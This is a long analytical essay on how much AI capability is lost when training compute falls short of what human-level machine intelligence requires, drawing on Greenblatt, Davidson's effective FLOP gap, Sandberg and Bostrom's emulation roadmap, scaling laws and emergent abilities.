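Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, expects weaker versions of any new approach to come first, and expects developers to combine them with language models. These early versions would use compute inefficiently, and might need a thousand times as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. He thinks somebody will use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes doubts that combining the new approach with language models would help. He thinks a brain-like system made to imitate people would learn less well and be no better than a language model.

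Greenblatt also used Byrnes's own example to estimate how much compute separates skilled human play from strongly superhuman play. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, improved from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. Redwood Research puts this gain at about 1.9 standard deviations among Go players for slightly less than three times the compute. Comparisons within a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and the program's final version used a larger network and much longer training. Greenblatt therefore estimated a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, though he expects a smaller gain for AI in general.

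Greenblatt places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman player 7.5 above the median, or 3 above the best person. Moving from the first level to the second would probably take 30 to 300 times as much compute. He calls this very small in some ways but "also not that small".

If the full compute were just enough to match the best human Go player, half of it would give a program ranked between about 50th and 500th among a million people. That program would still be an expert, although the best player would beat it in most games. A tenth of the compute would give a program between the top third and the top 1%, which might be only a decent amateur. Go is a single game with clear rules, so these results may not carry over to a job, but they show that AlphaZero's rapid rise is compatible with a fairly small loss from halving the compute.

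The time needed for a 30- to 300-fold increase in compute depends on how much hardware the first version uses. If that version fills the largest cluster, and the leading laboratory's compute grows fourfold each year, the increase would take between two and a half and four years. If the first version runs on one gaming card, as Byrnes expects, the developers would need only 30 to 300 cards, which they could rent in an afternoon. Greenblatt's figure therefore implies slow progress only if he is also right that the early versions will be inefficient.

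### Whether compute can be the missing gear

A clock missing one small gear has nearly all its parts but doesn't keep time. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on a personal wiki, collects several versions of the argument that AI could be like this. The last part needed could be a minor adjustment rather than a great discovery, provided that the other parts do little without it. In one version, an AI with an IQ of 30 is useless for AI research, but an AI with an IQ of 35 can automate some part of it, so the first project to reach 35 gets far ahead of the others.

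The wiki quotes Yudkowsky, who says that removing gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His example is feral children, who have human brains but lack the mental habits that other people would have taught them. He also accepts that evolution can't have added a literal missing gear, because each of our ancestors had to function without the parts that came later. But engineers who copy a finished design piece by piece, such as a modern steam engine, may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

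A laboratory that is short of compute can use what it has to build a machine that works less well, so the shortage is unlike a missing gear, which can stop a machine entirely. A small shortfall can remove most of the capability only where something else sets a minimum. A live telephone call, for example, requires a minimum speed, and twice as much compute might be enough to reach it. Memory can also set a minimum, because a model that doesn't fit in the available machines may not run at all. Software can often get around this by loading the model in parts, though the model then runs more slowly.

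Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a more serious possibility, that general intelligence needs many abilities and works only when each is good enough. Their examples of what current AI may lack, long-term memory and continuous learning, would probably require new software. But if that software existed, and extra compute improved planning, memory and the ability to notice mistakes at the same time, the last increase in compute could bring the weakest of these up to its minimum. A system that had failed at long projects would then begin to finish them.

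A shortfall in the weakest ability would remove most of the value of a system with half the compute only if most jobs needed that ability at about the same level. If some jobs needed much less of it than others, the laboratory would lose the most demanding work first and keep the rest.

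## The view that it depends on the kind of system

Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly argue about AI in general. Martin and Eth suspected that the answer depends on the kind of HLMI. The only reason they hint at, in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, is that statistical methods, which learn from data, may be more likely to gain abilities when developers scale them up. *Paths to high-level machine intelligence*, another post in the MTAIR series, includes routes to HLMI such as current deep learning with ordinary improvements, hybrids of statistical and symbolic AI, and whole brain emulation. Simulated evolution is another possible route. Each route uses compute for a different purpose, so a shortage of compute affects each one differently.

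### Deep learning

In deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, the developers choose the size of the network, so a laboratory with too little compute can always train a smaller one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Chinchilla" rule, under which model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. Half the compute is therefore enough to train a model with about 71% of the parameters on about 71% of the data, and a tenth is enough for about 32% of each.

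The smaller model makes more mistakes at nearly everything, but it needs less memory, so the hardware never stops it from working. How many more mistakes it makes depends on the scaling laws, and those mistakes matter more in some jobs than in others.

A laboratory with only half the chips may not need a smaller model, because it can reach the same total training compute by running for twice as long, such as six months instead of three. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would take two and a half years. If the laboratory's compute were growing fourfold a year, it would have 32 times as much by then, so it would do better to train a smaller model now and start the full-sized one later.

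### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a software model that behaves as the brain did. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for it in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop at Oxford. Nobody knows how much detail the model needs, so they considered eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. The workshop's consensus was that one of the following three levels would probably be enough.

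| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second at human speed | When $1 million buys the memory | When $1 million buys the processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons and state of connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2019–2042 |
| The same, plus ion channels and voltages | 10,000 | 10²² | 2019 | 2033–2068 |
| The same, plus concentrations of chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2029 | 2044–2087 |

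The years are projections from 2008. For processing, the earlier year follows the trend in supercomputers, and the later one follows the trend in ordinary computers.

Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it produces the same behaviour as the original, even at a different speed. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, adds that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, so a project that accepts a slow one could succeed earlier. For example, an emulated accountant with half the computing power needed to run at normal speed would do an eight-hour audit equally well in sixteen hours, or in eighty hours with a tenth of the power.

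Slowness is a bigger problem when the emulation has to learn. MTAIR's definition of HLMI also includes machines that learn tasks quickly by human standards, but an emulation running at a tenth of human speed would need thirty years to complete a three-year apprenticeship. It could do the work the original person already knew, but it would be poorly suited to most other jobs.

The first emulation might also be very expensive. Sandberg guesses that emulations start to compete with human workers at about $1 million each, but in his model a project may spend up to $1 billion on computing for the first one. It could therefore match a human's abilities and still cost a thousand times too much to be worth employing.

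### Why memory can be a threshold

A computer with too few processors can do the same operations one after another and reach the same result later. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an extreme case from 2005, when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and a million billion connections, the numbers their roadmap assumes for a human brain. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate on 27 processors.

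Memory is different, because the computer has to keep the state of every connection from one step to the next. Izhikevich's program saved memory by generating the connections again whenever it needed them. That works for an invented network, but an emulation has to reproduce the connections in a particular person's brain, which no formula can regenerate.

Suppose a computer has enough memory for only half of the 8,000 terabytes in the table's first row and keeps the other half on discs. If the discs delivered one terabyte a second, reading that half once would take over an hour. A program that went through the whole brain a thousand times per simulated second would then need 46 days to simulate one second. With enough memory but only half the processors needed to run in real time, it would need two seconds. A more efficient program might fetch each connection only when a signal arrived, perhaps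 once per simulated second, but that second would still take over an hour. If the discs were also too small, the emulation could not run without leaving out part of the brain.

In practice, the laboratory is more likely to lack processing power than memory. Going from the first row of the table to the second raises the memory by a quarter and the processing ten-thousandfold. Sandberg thinks storage will very likely be sufficient many years before processing is. So a laboratory that can't run an emulation at full speed can probably still store one and run it slowly.

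### An unfinished emulation

The laboratory would be much worse off if it lacked part of the scan or had the wrong model of a neuron. Martin and Eth give emulation as a likely example of a missing gear, since getting 99% of the way there presumably gives far less than 99% of the ability. A small error in the rule for how connections strengthen would affect every connection in the brain at once, and might cause a permanent seizure rather than slight forgetfulness. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a complete scan and a list of the brain's parts would still be useful to neuroscientists, but neither can do a person's work.

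A shortage of compute can lead to the same failure if the laboratory simulates less detail to save processing. Moving from the table's second row to its first would reduce the processing by a factor of 10,000. But Sandberg assumes that a simulation coarser than a certain resolution lacks functions that matter, so the laboratory might replace a slow mind with something that isn't a mind. Accepting the slow emulation or practising on animals would be safer. A macaque has about 14% as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a person, so a tenth of the compute needed to emulate a person at natural speed would run a macaque emulation at about 70% of natural speed.

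### Simulated evolution

Simulated evolution uses compute to search for a mind by generating many candidates, testing them, and making variations of the best ones. A laboratory that runs out of compute has to stop early, and the candidates it has by then depend on how the search works.

If success is mostly luck, a laboratory with too little compute may have nothing. Suppose that each unit of compute gives the same small chance of finding HLMI, and that the "required" amount is the amount that gives a 90% chance of success. Half of that amount gives a 68% chance, and a tenth gives a 21% chance. The expected loss from halving the compute is modest, but a laboratory that fails does not have a partial version of HLMI.

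If each generation in an evolutionary search builds on the last, stopping the search early leaves an ancestor of HLMI. On Earth, roughly 600 million years passed between the first nervous systems and modern people. A tenth of the way through, there were only fairly simple sea creatures, and halfway through, there were early reptiles on land. Time is a crude substitute for compute, but neither kind of animal could do much of the work people are paid for. Developers could improve on this by selecting for useful work at every stage, as Christiano says they do with AI in general. They would still have to guess how long the search will take. The fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth doesn't show that it was likely to, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it did.

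### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system combines a learned part, such as a network that suggests ideas, with a symbolic part that follows explicit rules, such as a planner or a proof checker. Too little training compute causes the learned part to make more mistakes. How much this matters depends on how the symbolic part handles those mistakes.

When a neural network suggests the steps of a proof, a proof checker can reject the bad ones. If a weaker network suggests a valid step half as often, the system needs about twice as many attempts but finds the same proof in the end, so it is slow in the same way as an emulation with too few processors. A planner that doesn't check its network's output has no such protection. If the network mistakes a bottle of bleach for vinegar, the planner will put bleach in a salad dressing, even though the rest of its reasoning is correct.

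The symbolic part may also need a lot of compute. If a planner has ten options at every step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much compute. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute can therefore plan one fewer step ahead, and one with half can check only half of the possibilities at the last step. This makes little difference to most plans, but a plan that goes wrong at exactly that step can fail completely.

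### When hardware or software comes last

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from the argument of several AI optimists that processing power beyond that of the human brain will soon be cheap, that the software will probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the same work, describes what happens if the software takes longer.

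If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will probably need about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. Further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the last requirement, hardware will already be more powerful than necessary, and the developers can immediately run many copies or much faster ones. Sandberg concludes that the transition would be fairly gradual if it came early and sharp if it came late, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, which suggests a sharp transition.

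The argument works well for emulation, where running the model takes the most compute. Sandberg later generated 100,000 random scenarios for how emulation might arrive. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. He expects plenty of warning when hardware comes last, because emulations of smaller animals will work first. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress. But when he used a different set of historical data on computer prices, hardware came last in only 32% of scenarios and neuroscience in 51%. Sandberg says the predictions mostly combine his own guesses.

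Deep learning fits the argument less well, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A laboratory with barely enough compute to train HLMI could use the same machines to run many copies once training ended. So even if hardware limited the development of HLMI, there could be much more hardware than one copy needs when it arrived.

### Whether hardware is the last thing missing now

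In 2010 Sandberg thought that software was probably the real problem. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He inferred that AI needed rare insights, and that ten times as many researchers would probably not find them ten times as fast.

Disappointing progress over forty years, despite a billionfold increase in compute, is weaker evidence than it seems that AI lacked something besides hardware. In chess, Go and protein folding, exponential increases in compute have brought only linear gains, according to *Summary*, a forum post about the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. A billionfold increase is nine tenfold increases. If each one adds a fixed amount of ability, the total gain is nine such amounts, which would look disappointing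 even if hardware were the only thing missing.

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that hardware and software can be separated so cleanly. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues replaced improved components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Together, the improved components they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

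They then trained LSTMs, a type of network common before 2017, and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the amounts of compute developers were using in 2017, the Transformer's estimated advantage is about 77-fold. By extrapolating further, the team could explain a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the switch to the Transformer and the better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale.

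The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion. A small mistake in estimating how quickly error falls as compute grows in tiny models becomes a large one at the scale of 2023 models. Several earlier studies also found that changing a network's design hardly affects this rate.

If the result is right, a shortage of compute does more harm when the algorithm is good. A Transformer's error falls faster than an LSTM's as compute increases, so taking away nine-tenths of the compute sets the Transformer back further. A good algorithm may also look ordinary until researchers have enough hardware to see its advantage. They could discover the right method for HLMI, test it on a small model, see a modest gain and move on. Years later, someone with a bigger computer might revive it and announce a software breakthrough,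 although the earlier researchers had lacked hardware.

Other researchers think present systems lack something no amount of compute can supply. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the view that true general intelligence may need major breakthroughs beyond current deep learning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Byrnes's forecast of a more brain-like algorithm is a version of the same view. If they are right, more compute would improve a language model without making it an HLMI, and any jump to HLMI would depend on how much the missing software adds.

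This is difficult to test because better algorithms lower the compute that HLMI requires. Suppose that today's methods could produce HLMI with 1,000 times as much compute as the leading laboratory has. HLMI would then look hardware-limited. If somebody found a method that was 1,000 times as efficient, the existing machines could produce HLMI, and it would look software-limited in hindsight. Both descriptions fit the laboratory's position equally well on the day before the discovery. The amount of compute that a new method saves may not be fixed either, since Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests that the same method could save much less at a small scale than at a large one.

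LeCun's position differs from the hardware-limited one only if no affordable amount of compute would get language models to high-level machine intelligence. If they failed to improve at a skill through several tenfold increases in compute, that would be evidence for his position, though the next increase might still produce the skill. Steady improvement would be evidence against his position, but only for the skills that researchers have measured.

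## How much capability each tenfold increase in compute buys near the human level

Most developers now build AI with deep learning, and those who are short of training compute end up with a smaller model that makes more mistakes. How much worse the model gets depends on *s*, the capability that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Nobody has measured *s* for paid work near the human level. Researchers have instead used prediction error, exam scores and educated guesses about how much of the economy's work a system could do.

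### Prediction error

The usual scaling law has this form:

error = *E* + *k* ÷ computeᵃ

*E* is the floor, the error that remains however much compute the developers use, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other term is the reducible error, and the exponent *a* determines how fast it falls as compute grows. The constant *k* cancels out when we compare two amounts of compute, so the reducible error is 2ᵃ times as large with half the compute and 10ᵃ times as large with a tenth.

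The constants behind the Chinchilla rule imply an exponent of about 0.15 for language models whose size and data grow in balance. With half the compute, the reducible error is 11% higher, and with a tenth, it is 41% higher. Droppo and Elibol (2021), whose results appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, found a steeper exponent of 0.197 for Transformers trained on speech, which makes the increases 15% and 57%. Both fits are several years old, and the companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish their constants.

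Cutting compute raises a model's total error by a much smaller percentage than it raises the error above the floor, because most of the total can be floor, which more compute can't remove. If the floor makes up 90% of the total, cutting compute to a tenth raises the total by only about 4% at the Chinchilla exponent.

Under the formula, halving the compute also adds the same percentage to the reducible error whether the model is tiny or close to HLMI. This is good evidence that prediction error changes smoothly with compute, but not that usefulness does. A 4% increase in errors could be harmless or ruinous to an employer, depending on which errors they are.

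### Exam scores

Exam scores are a closer measure of the ability to do a job than prediction error is. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for each model's developer and release date, they found that a tenfold increase in training compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of the score, which multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.2.

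Suppose a model with the full compute gets 90% of the questions right, or nine right for every one wrong. On this slope, a model with a tenth of the compute would get about four right for every one wrong, or 80%, which means twice as many mistakes. A model with half the compute would do nearly as well as the full-compute model, getting about 88% right.

The loss in percentage points is larger in the middle of the scale. If the full model scored 50%, a model with a tenth of the compute would score 31%, and one with half the compute would score 44%. Going from 10% to 90% would take about five and a half tenfold increases in compute.

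The training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues calculate that this growth alone can explain the whole improvement in the top score. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Among all 809 models, though, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance.

Much of the remaining variation in efficiency is between models from the same company. After adjusting for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a mathematics test, it would need 186 times as much. An efficient model can therefore outperform an inefficient one that used ten times as much compute.

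MTAIR's question holds the algorithms fixed, so it can't be answered from this variation, but the variation does make the slope less certain. For example, if companies tended to save their best data and methods for their largest models, 0.79 would overstate the effect of compute alone.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's effective FLOP gap is more relevant to HLMI than any exam because it concerns the economy's tasks. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) argues for a best guess of four OOMs between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do essentially all of them, though he considers anything from about one to about eight plausible.

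"Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the changes needed to use the AI, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought that a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

The smaller the compute gap between a system that can do a fifth of all tasks and one that can do nearly all of them, the more capability is lost from having too little compute. If the share of tasks rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase adds 80 percentage points if the gap is one OOM, 20 points if it is four and 10 points if it is eight. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute needed for all tasks would then have a system that does 20%, 80% or 90% of them, respectively.

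Davidson's model comes close to this even rise. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he explains that he interpolates between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the model's code places the requirement for 50% of tasks four-sevenths of the way down from the 100% requirement to the 20% requirement, and joins the three points with straight lines. The share of tasks therefore rises a little faster between 50% and 100% than in an even rise.

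| Effective FLOP gap | Half the compute, even rise | Half the compute, Davidson's code | A tenth of the compute, even rise | A tenth of the compute, Davidson's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 76% | 74% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 OOMs | 94% | 93% | 80% | 78% |
| 8 OOMs | 97% | 97% | 90% | 89% |

Davidson's best guess is that a system with half the compute HLMI needs is nearly as capable as HLMI, and that one with a tenth can still do most of the economy's cognitive work. At the low end of his range, a system with a tenth of the compute can do only a fifth of that work. His range is wide enough to fit both the view that small shortfalls in compute matter little and the view that they matter a lot.

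Other economic models also link compute to the tasks AI can do. In *GATE* (2025), for example, more compute and better algorithms expand the set of tasks, so its forecasts presumably depend on how many tasks each tenfold increase in compute adds.

### Why the gap might be large or small

The main reason to expect a large gap is that the economy's tasks vary widely, and AI suits some much better than others. Davidson's extrapolation of the scores of OpenAI's GPT models suggested that mastering some language benchmarks would probably take about four orders of magnitude less compute than mastering others. He expected the gap between jobs to be larger, since jobs differ in more ways than benchmarks do.

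He also compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times as large. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

Training for long tasks could make the gap even larger. A model that practises on ten-second problems gets feedback far more often than one that practises on month-long projects. If ten-second problems were enough to learn the easiest 20% of tasks but the hardest tasks required practice on month-long projects, the hardest would need roughly five orders of magnitude more compute for that reason alone.

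On the other hand, Davidson thinks the relation between brain size and intelligence suggests a gap of only about two orders of magnitude. He also notes that automating part of a job is difficult in practice. A company that wants software to do a fifth of its clerks' tasks may have to reorganise the whole office, and might not bother until the software can do nearly everything. AI that can *readily* do 20% of tasks would therefore be quite close to AI that can do them all.

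The total compute that HLMI needs also limits the gap. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, and he thought that 10²⁷ would not be enough to do 20% of tasks, so the gap had to be smaller than nine OOMs. He also ran his simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹, which by the same reasoning limits the gap to at most four OOMs. People who think HLMI needs relatively little compute should therefore expect capability to rise more steeply with compute as AI approaches HLMI.

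This also affected his main simulations. He discarded random draws in which AI could already have automated more of the economy than it plausibly had, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. If the share of tasks AI can do rose evenly with each OOM, a system with a tenth of the required compute would do 76% of tasks. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same work, gives a median of three to four OOMs.

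### Criticism of the estimate

Scott Alexander reviewed the work on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and wrote that the estimate of the gap rests on "a lot of hand-wavy considerations". He thinks every number in the model is at best an educated guess. He also contrasts Davidson's smooth curve with one containing a sudden jump, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, might draw. They think somebody might invent a kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, and they don't claim that any particular amount of compute would cause the jump. This is a disagreement about software, so it doesn't settle how much capability a given algorithm gains from more compute.

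*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, which reviews a draft of Davidson's report, objects to some of his evidence, which was how much compute AI needed to go from weak to strong human performance within a single domain, such as Go. AI had passed the best people in some domains before it could compete at all in others, so progress within one domain could badly underestimate the gap between the easiest paid task and the hardest. It could also overestimate the gap, because only the very best Go players earn a living from the game and most of the improvement from beginner to champion has no market value.

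The reviewer also disagrees with how Davidson combined his evidence. Several of Davidson's estimates are lower bounds, so the combined figure should not be lower than the highest of them. The reviewer would put the most weight on the differences between benchmarks and treat four OOMs as a minimum. Tasks that require reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, may need at least four more, which would bring the total above eight if the economy depends on the hardest of these tasks.

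If the reviewer is right about the gap, a shortage of compute reduces capability less than Davidson's best guess implies. But this is not a prediction of slow progress.

The reviewer also thought that a new trick, like getting a model to write out its reasoning before answering, might take AI to full automation within a few years. Davidson's gap doesn't account for such an advance.

Another problem is that effective compute treats better algorithms as a fixed multiplier, although the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The reviewer calculates from the speech results that this advantage would grow by another factor of about 150 between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues add that measured progress depends on which older algorithm is used as the reference, and can look unlimited against one and non-existent against another. A gap of four orders of magnitude in effective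 compute may therefore not correspond to any fixed amount of hardware.

The most serious limitation for estimating the effect of a small shortfall in compute is that the gap gives only an average slope. With a gap of four OOMs, the share of tasks could reach 95% after three OOMs and then rise slowly, or it could stay at 40% until the last OOM and then jump. The percentages in the table follow from the assumption that progress is nearly even. Davidson tentatively gives a probability of about 6% to a jump near the human range worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

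### Standard deviations of professional ability

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate is for AI that already competes with skilled professionals, so it is closer to the range that matters here. In a Redwood Research post, he estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession, and also provides three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. He says that 1.2 sounds too precise and that he means a bit above 1, with huge error bars.

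He started with exams that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had taken, and converted their percentile ranks among human candidates into standard deviations. GPT-4 was better by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. He thinks GPT-4 had between 1 and 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per OOM.

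Greenblatt's other data come from OpenAI's reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and the AIME, a mathematics competition, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one standard deviation better than o1. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. He finds it plausible that compute increased by about the same factor from o1-preview to o1.

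Some of the gain may have come from better algorithms or data, as he acknowledges. If o3's methods were also twice as efficient as o1's, its effective compute rose twentyfold, and the gain was only about 0.77 standard deviations per tenfold increase. A laboratory that lacked only chips would then lose less capability for each tenfold shortfall in compute.

Another weakness could make the true figure higher. Greenblatt mixes standard deviations among exam candidates with standard deviations among professionals. Professionals have already passed many rounds of selection, so they probably differ less in ability than exam candidates. The same improvement would then move a model further up the ranking of professionals than the ranking of candidates.

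His higher figure for Go, 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, came from AlphaGo Zero, which searched through possible moves while it played. He thinks the gain without that search might have been closer to 1 standard deviation. He also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, crossed the human range much more slowly. Language models also begin by imitating people, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure for them.

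Suppose that HLMI matches an expert three standard deviations above the median of a profession. About one member in 740 is that good. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, a system with half the compute would match the top one in 240, and a system with a tenth would be 1.8 standard deviations above the median, or in the top one in 28. In a profession of two million people, the full system would rank around 2,700th, the one with half the compute around 8,300th and the one with a tenth around 72,000th.

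Greenblatt also offers a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in compute improves a system's rank 20-fold. Under this rule, a system that matches the one-in-740 expert would drop to one in 37 with a tenth of the compute and to one in 300 with half. The two rules give nearly the same results in this range, but very different ones for AI far above the best people.

The result changes much more if the top of the Go range is right. At 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, halving the compute would turn the one-in-740 expert into a one-in-28 expert, and cutting it to a tenth would leave the system worse than 84% of the profession.

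HLMI may not require expert-level performance, since MTAIR defines it in terms of performing the tasks that people perform. If the system with full compute only matched the median accountant, then by Greenblatt's estimate a system with half the compute would be better than about 36% of accountants, and one with a tenth would be better than about 12%. People who rank that low are usually still employed as accountants. This suggests that a system with a tenth of the compute might still be able to do most of an occupation's tasks, provided that its weaknesses resemble those of weak human accountants.

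### The capability index and training compute

A more direct approach is to plot the ability of many models against the compute that went into them. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, presented in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. The method assumes no relation between compute and performance, so any relation that appears in a chart comes from the data.

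How much an additional index point raises a model's score depends on the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with a steep slope, and about 35 on one with a shallow slope.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the leading laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms keep improving at the rate in *Takeoff speeds update*, about tenfold between 2022 and 2024, effective compute grows by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, and each tenfold increase is worth roughly 13 points. On a benchmark where scores rise steeply with capability, cutting compute to a tenth would lower a score of 80% to about 20%, and halving compute would lower it to 64%. On a benchmark where scores rise slowly, the same cuts would lower it to 59% and 75%.

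These losses are larger than the ones from MMLU-Pro, but the conversion is weak evidence because it assumes that all of a year's progress came from an assumed increase in effective compute. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year, less than half as fast as the overall frontier. At that rate, a tenfold increase in effective compute would be worth between 5 and 6 points. A change in training methods can therefore more than double the apparent gain from each tenfold increase.

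Comparing individual models would be better if their training compute were public. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models on two benchmarks using estimates of their compute and found the expected upward trend. But newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Many of the best models, including o1, are missing from the comparison because Epoch AI had no estimate of their compute.

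The index has the same problem. Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, and it tests small models less consistently because it prioritizes frontier models. The comparison is therefore weakest for the systems closest to HLMI, and it often lacks the smaller systems that would show how much capability is lost when compute is short.

The chart can be misleading. For example, GPT-5 (August 2025) is more capable than GPT-4.5 (February 2025) but probably used less training compute, so a line through the two would show capability falling as compute rises. The likely explanation is that OpenAI changed how it trained its models. Outsiders have little reliable information about the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026, so the chart can't yet show whether capability now rises more steeply with compute.

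### How to measure the slope

A laboratory could measure *s* by training the same kind of model with full compute and with a half, a tenth and a hundredth of that amount. The models would use the same algorithms, data sources and inference compute per task, but each would have the best size for its training compute. The laboratory would also reduce the later stages of training in proportion. Greenblatt had no such set of runs for Go, so he had to estimate his figure from the progress of a single run.

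The models would then do a representative sample of paid work, including projects that take people weeks. Professionals would judge the results without knowing which model or person had produced them. Comparing released models can't replace this experiment, because differences in how companies make their models would easily hide the effect of halving the compute. A 41-fold spread in efficiency is about 1.6 OOMs, while halving the compute is a change of only 0.3 OOMs.

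The three smaller runs would together add 61% to the cost of training. Dropping the half-sized run would reduce the extra cost to 11%, but the experiment would no longer directly test the smaller of the two shortfalls.

The laboratory would have to choose its scale for measuring capability in advance, because the choice affects whether progress appears to slow down. On the MMLU-Pro slope, models with a hundredth, a tenth and all of the compute might score 65%, 80% and 90%. The gain falls from 15 percentage points to 10, but the ratio of right answers to wrong ones slightly more than doubles at each step. For HLMI, the most useful scale is probably the wage-weighted share of paid tasks that a model does well enough for an employer to accept.

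One experiment would give the slope only for the current generation of models. The laboratory would need to repeat it as its systems approached HLMI, using the same tasks and the same standard for acceptable work. If cutting compute to a tenth reduced the amount of paid work a model could do by more in each new generation, the slope would be getting steeper. Developers would then have measured evidence that the last increase in compute could bring a jump in capability.

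## Whether abilities appear suddenly as training compute grows

Prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but performance on a particular task can stay at chance level through several tenfold increases in compute and then improve steeply. If many of the abilities that paid work requires appeared this way just below the compute needed for high-level machine intelligence, a laboratory with half that compute could lack most of them.

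### Abilities that small models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities it calls emergent, meaning that small models lack them and large models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. In many cases, the model was shown a few worked examples and then had to answer a new question.

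| Ability | Model that first showed it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Doing better on maths problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
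| Answering truthfully on questions designed to catch GPT-3 out | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
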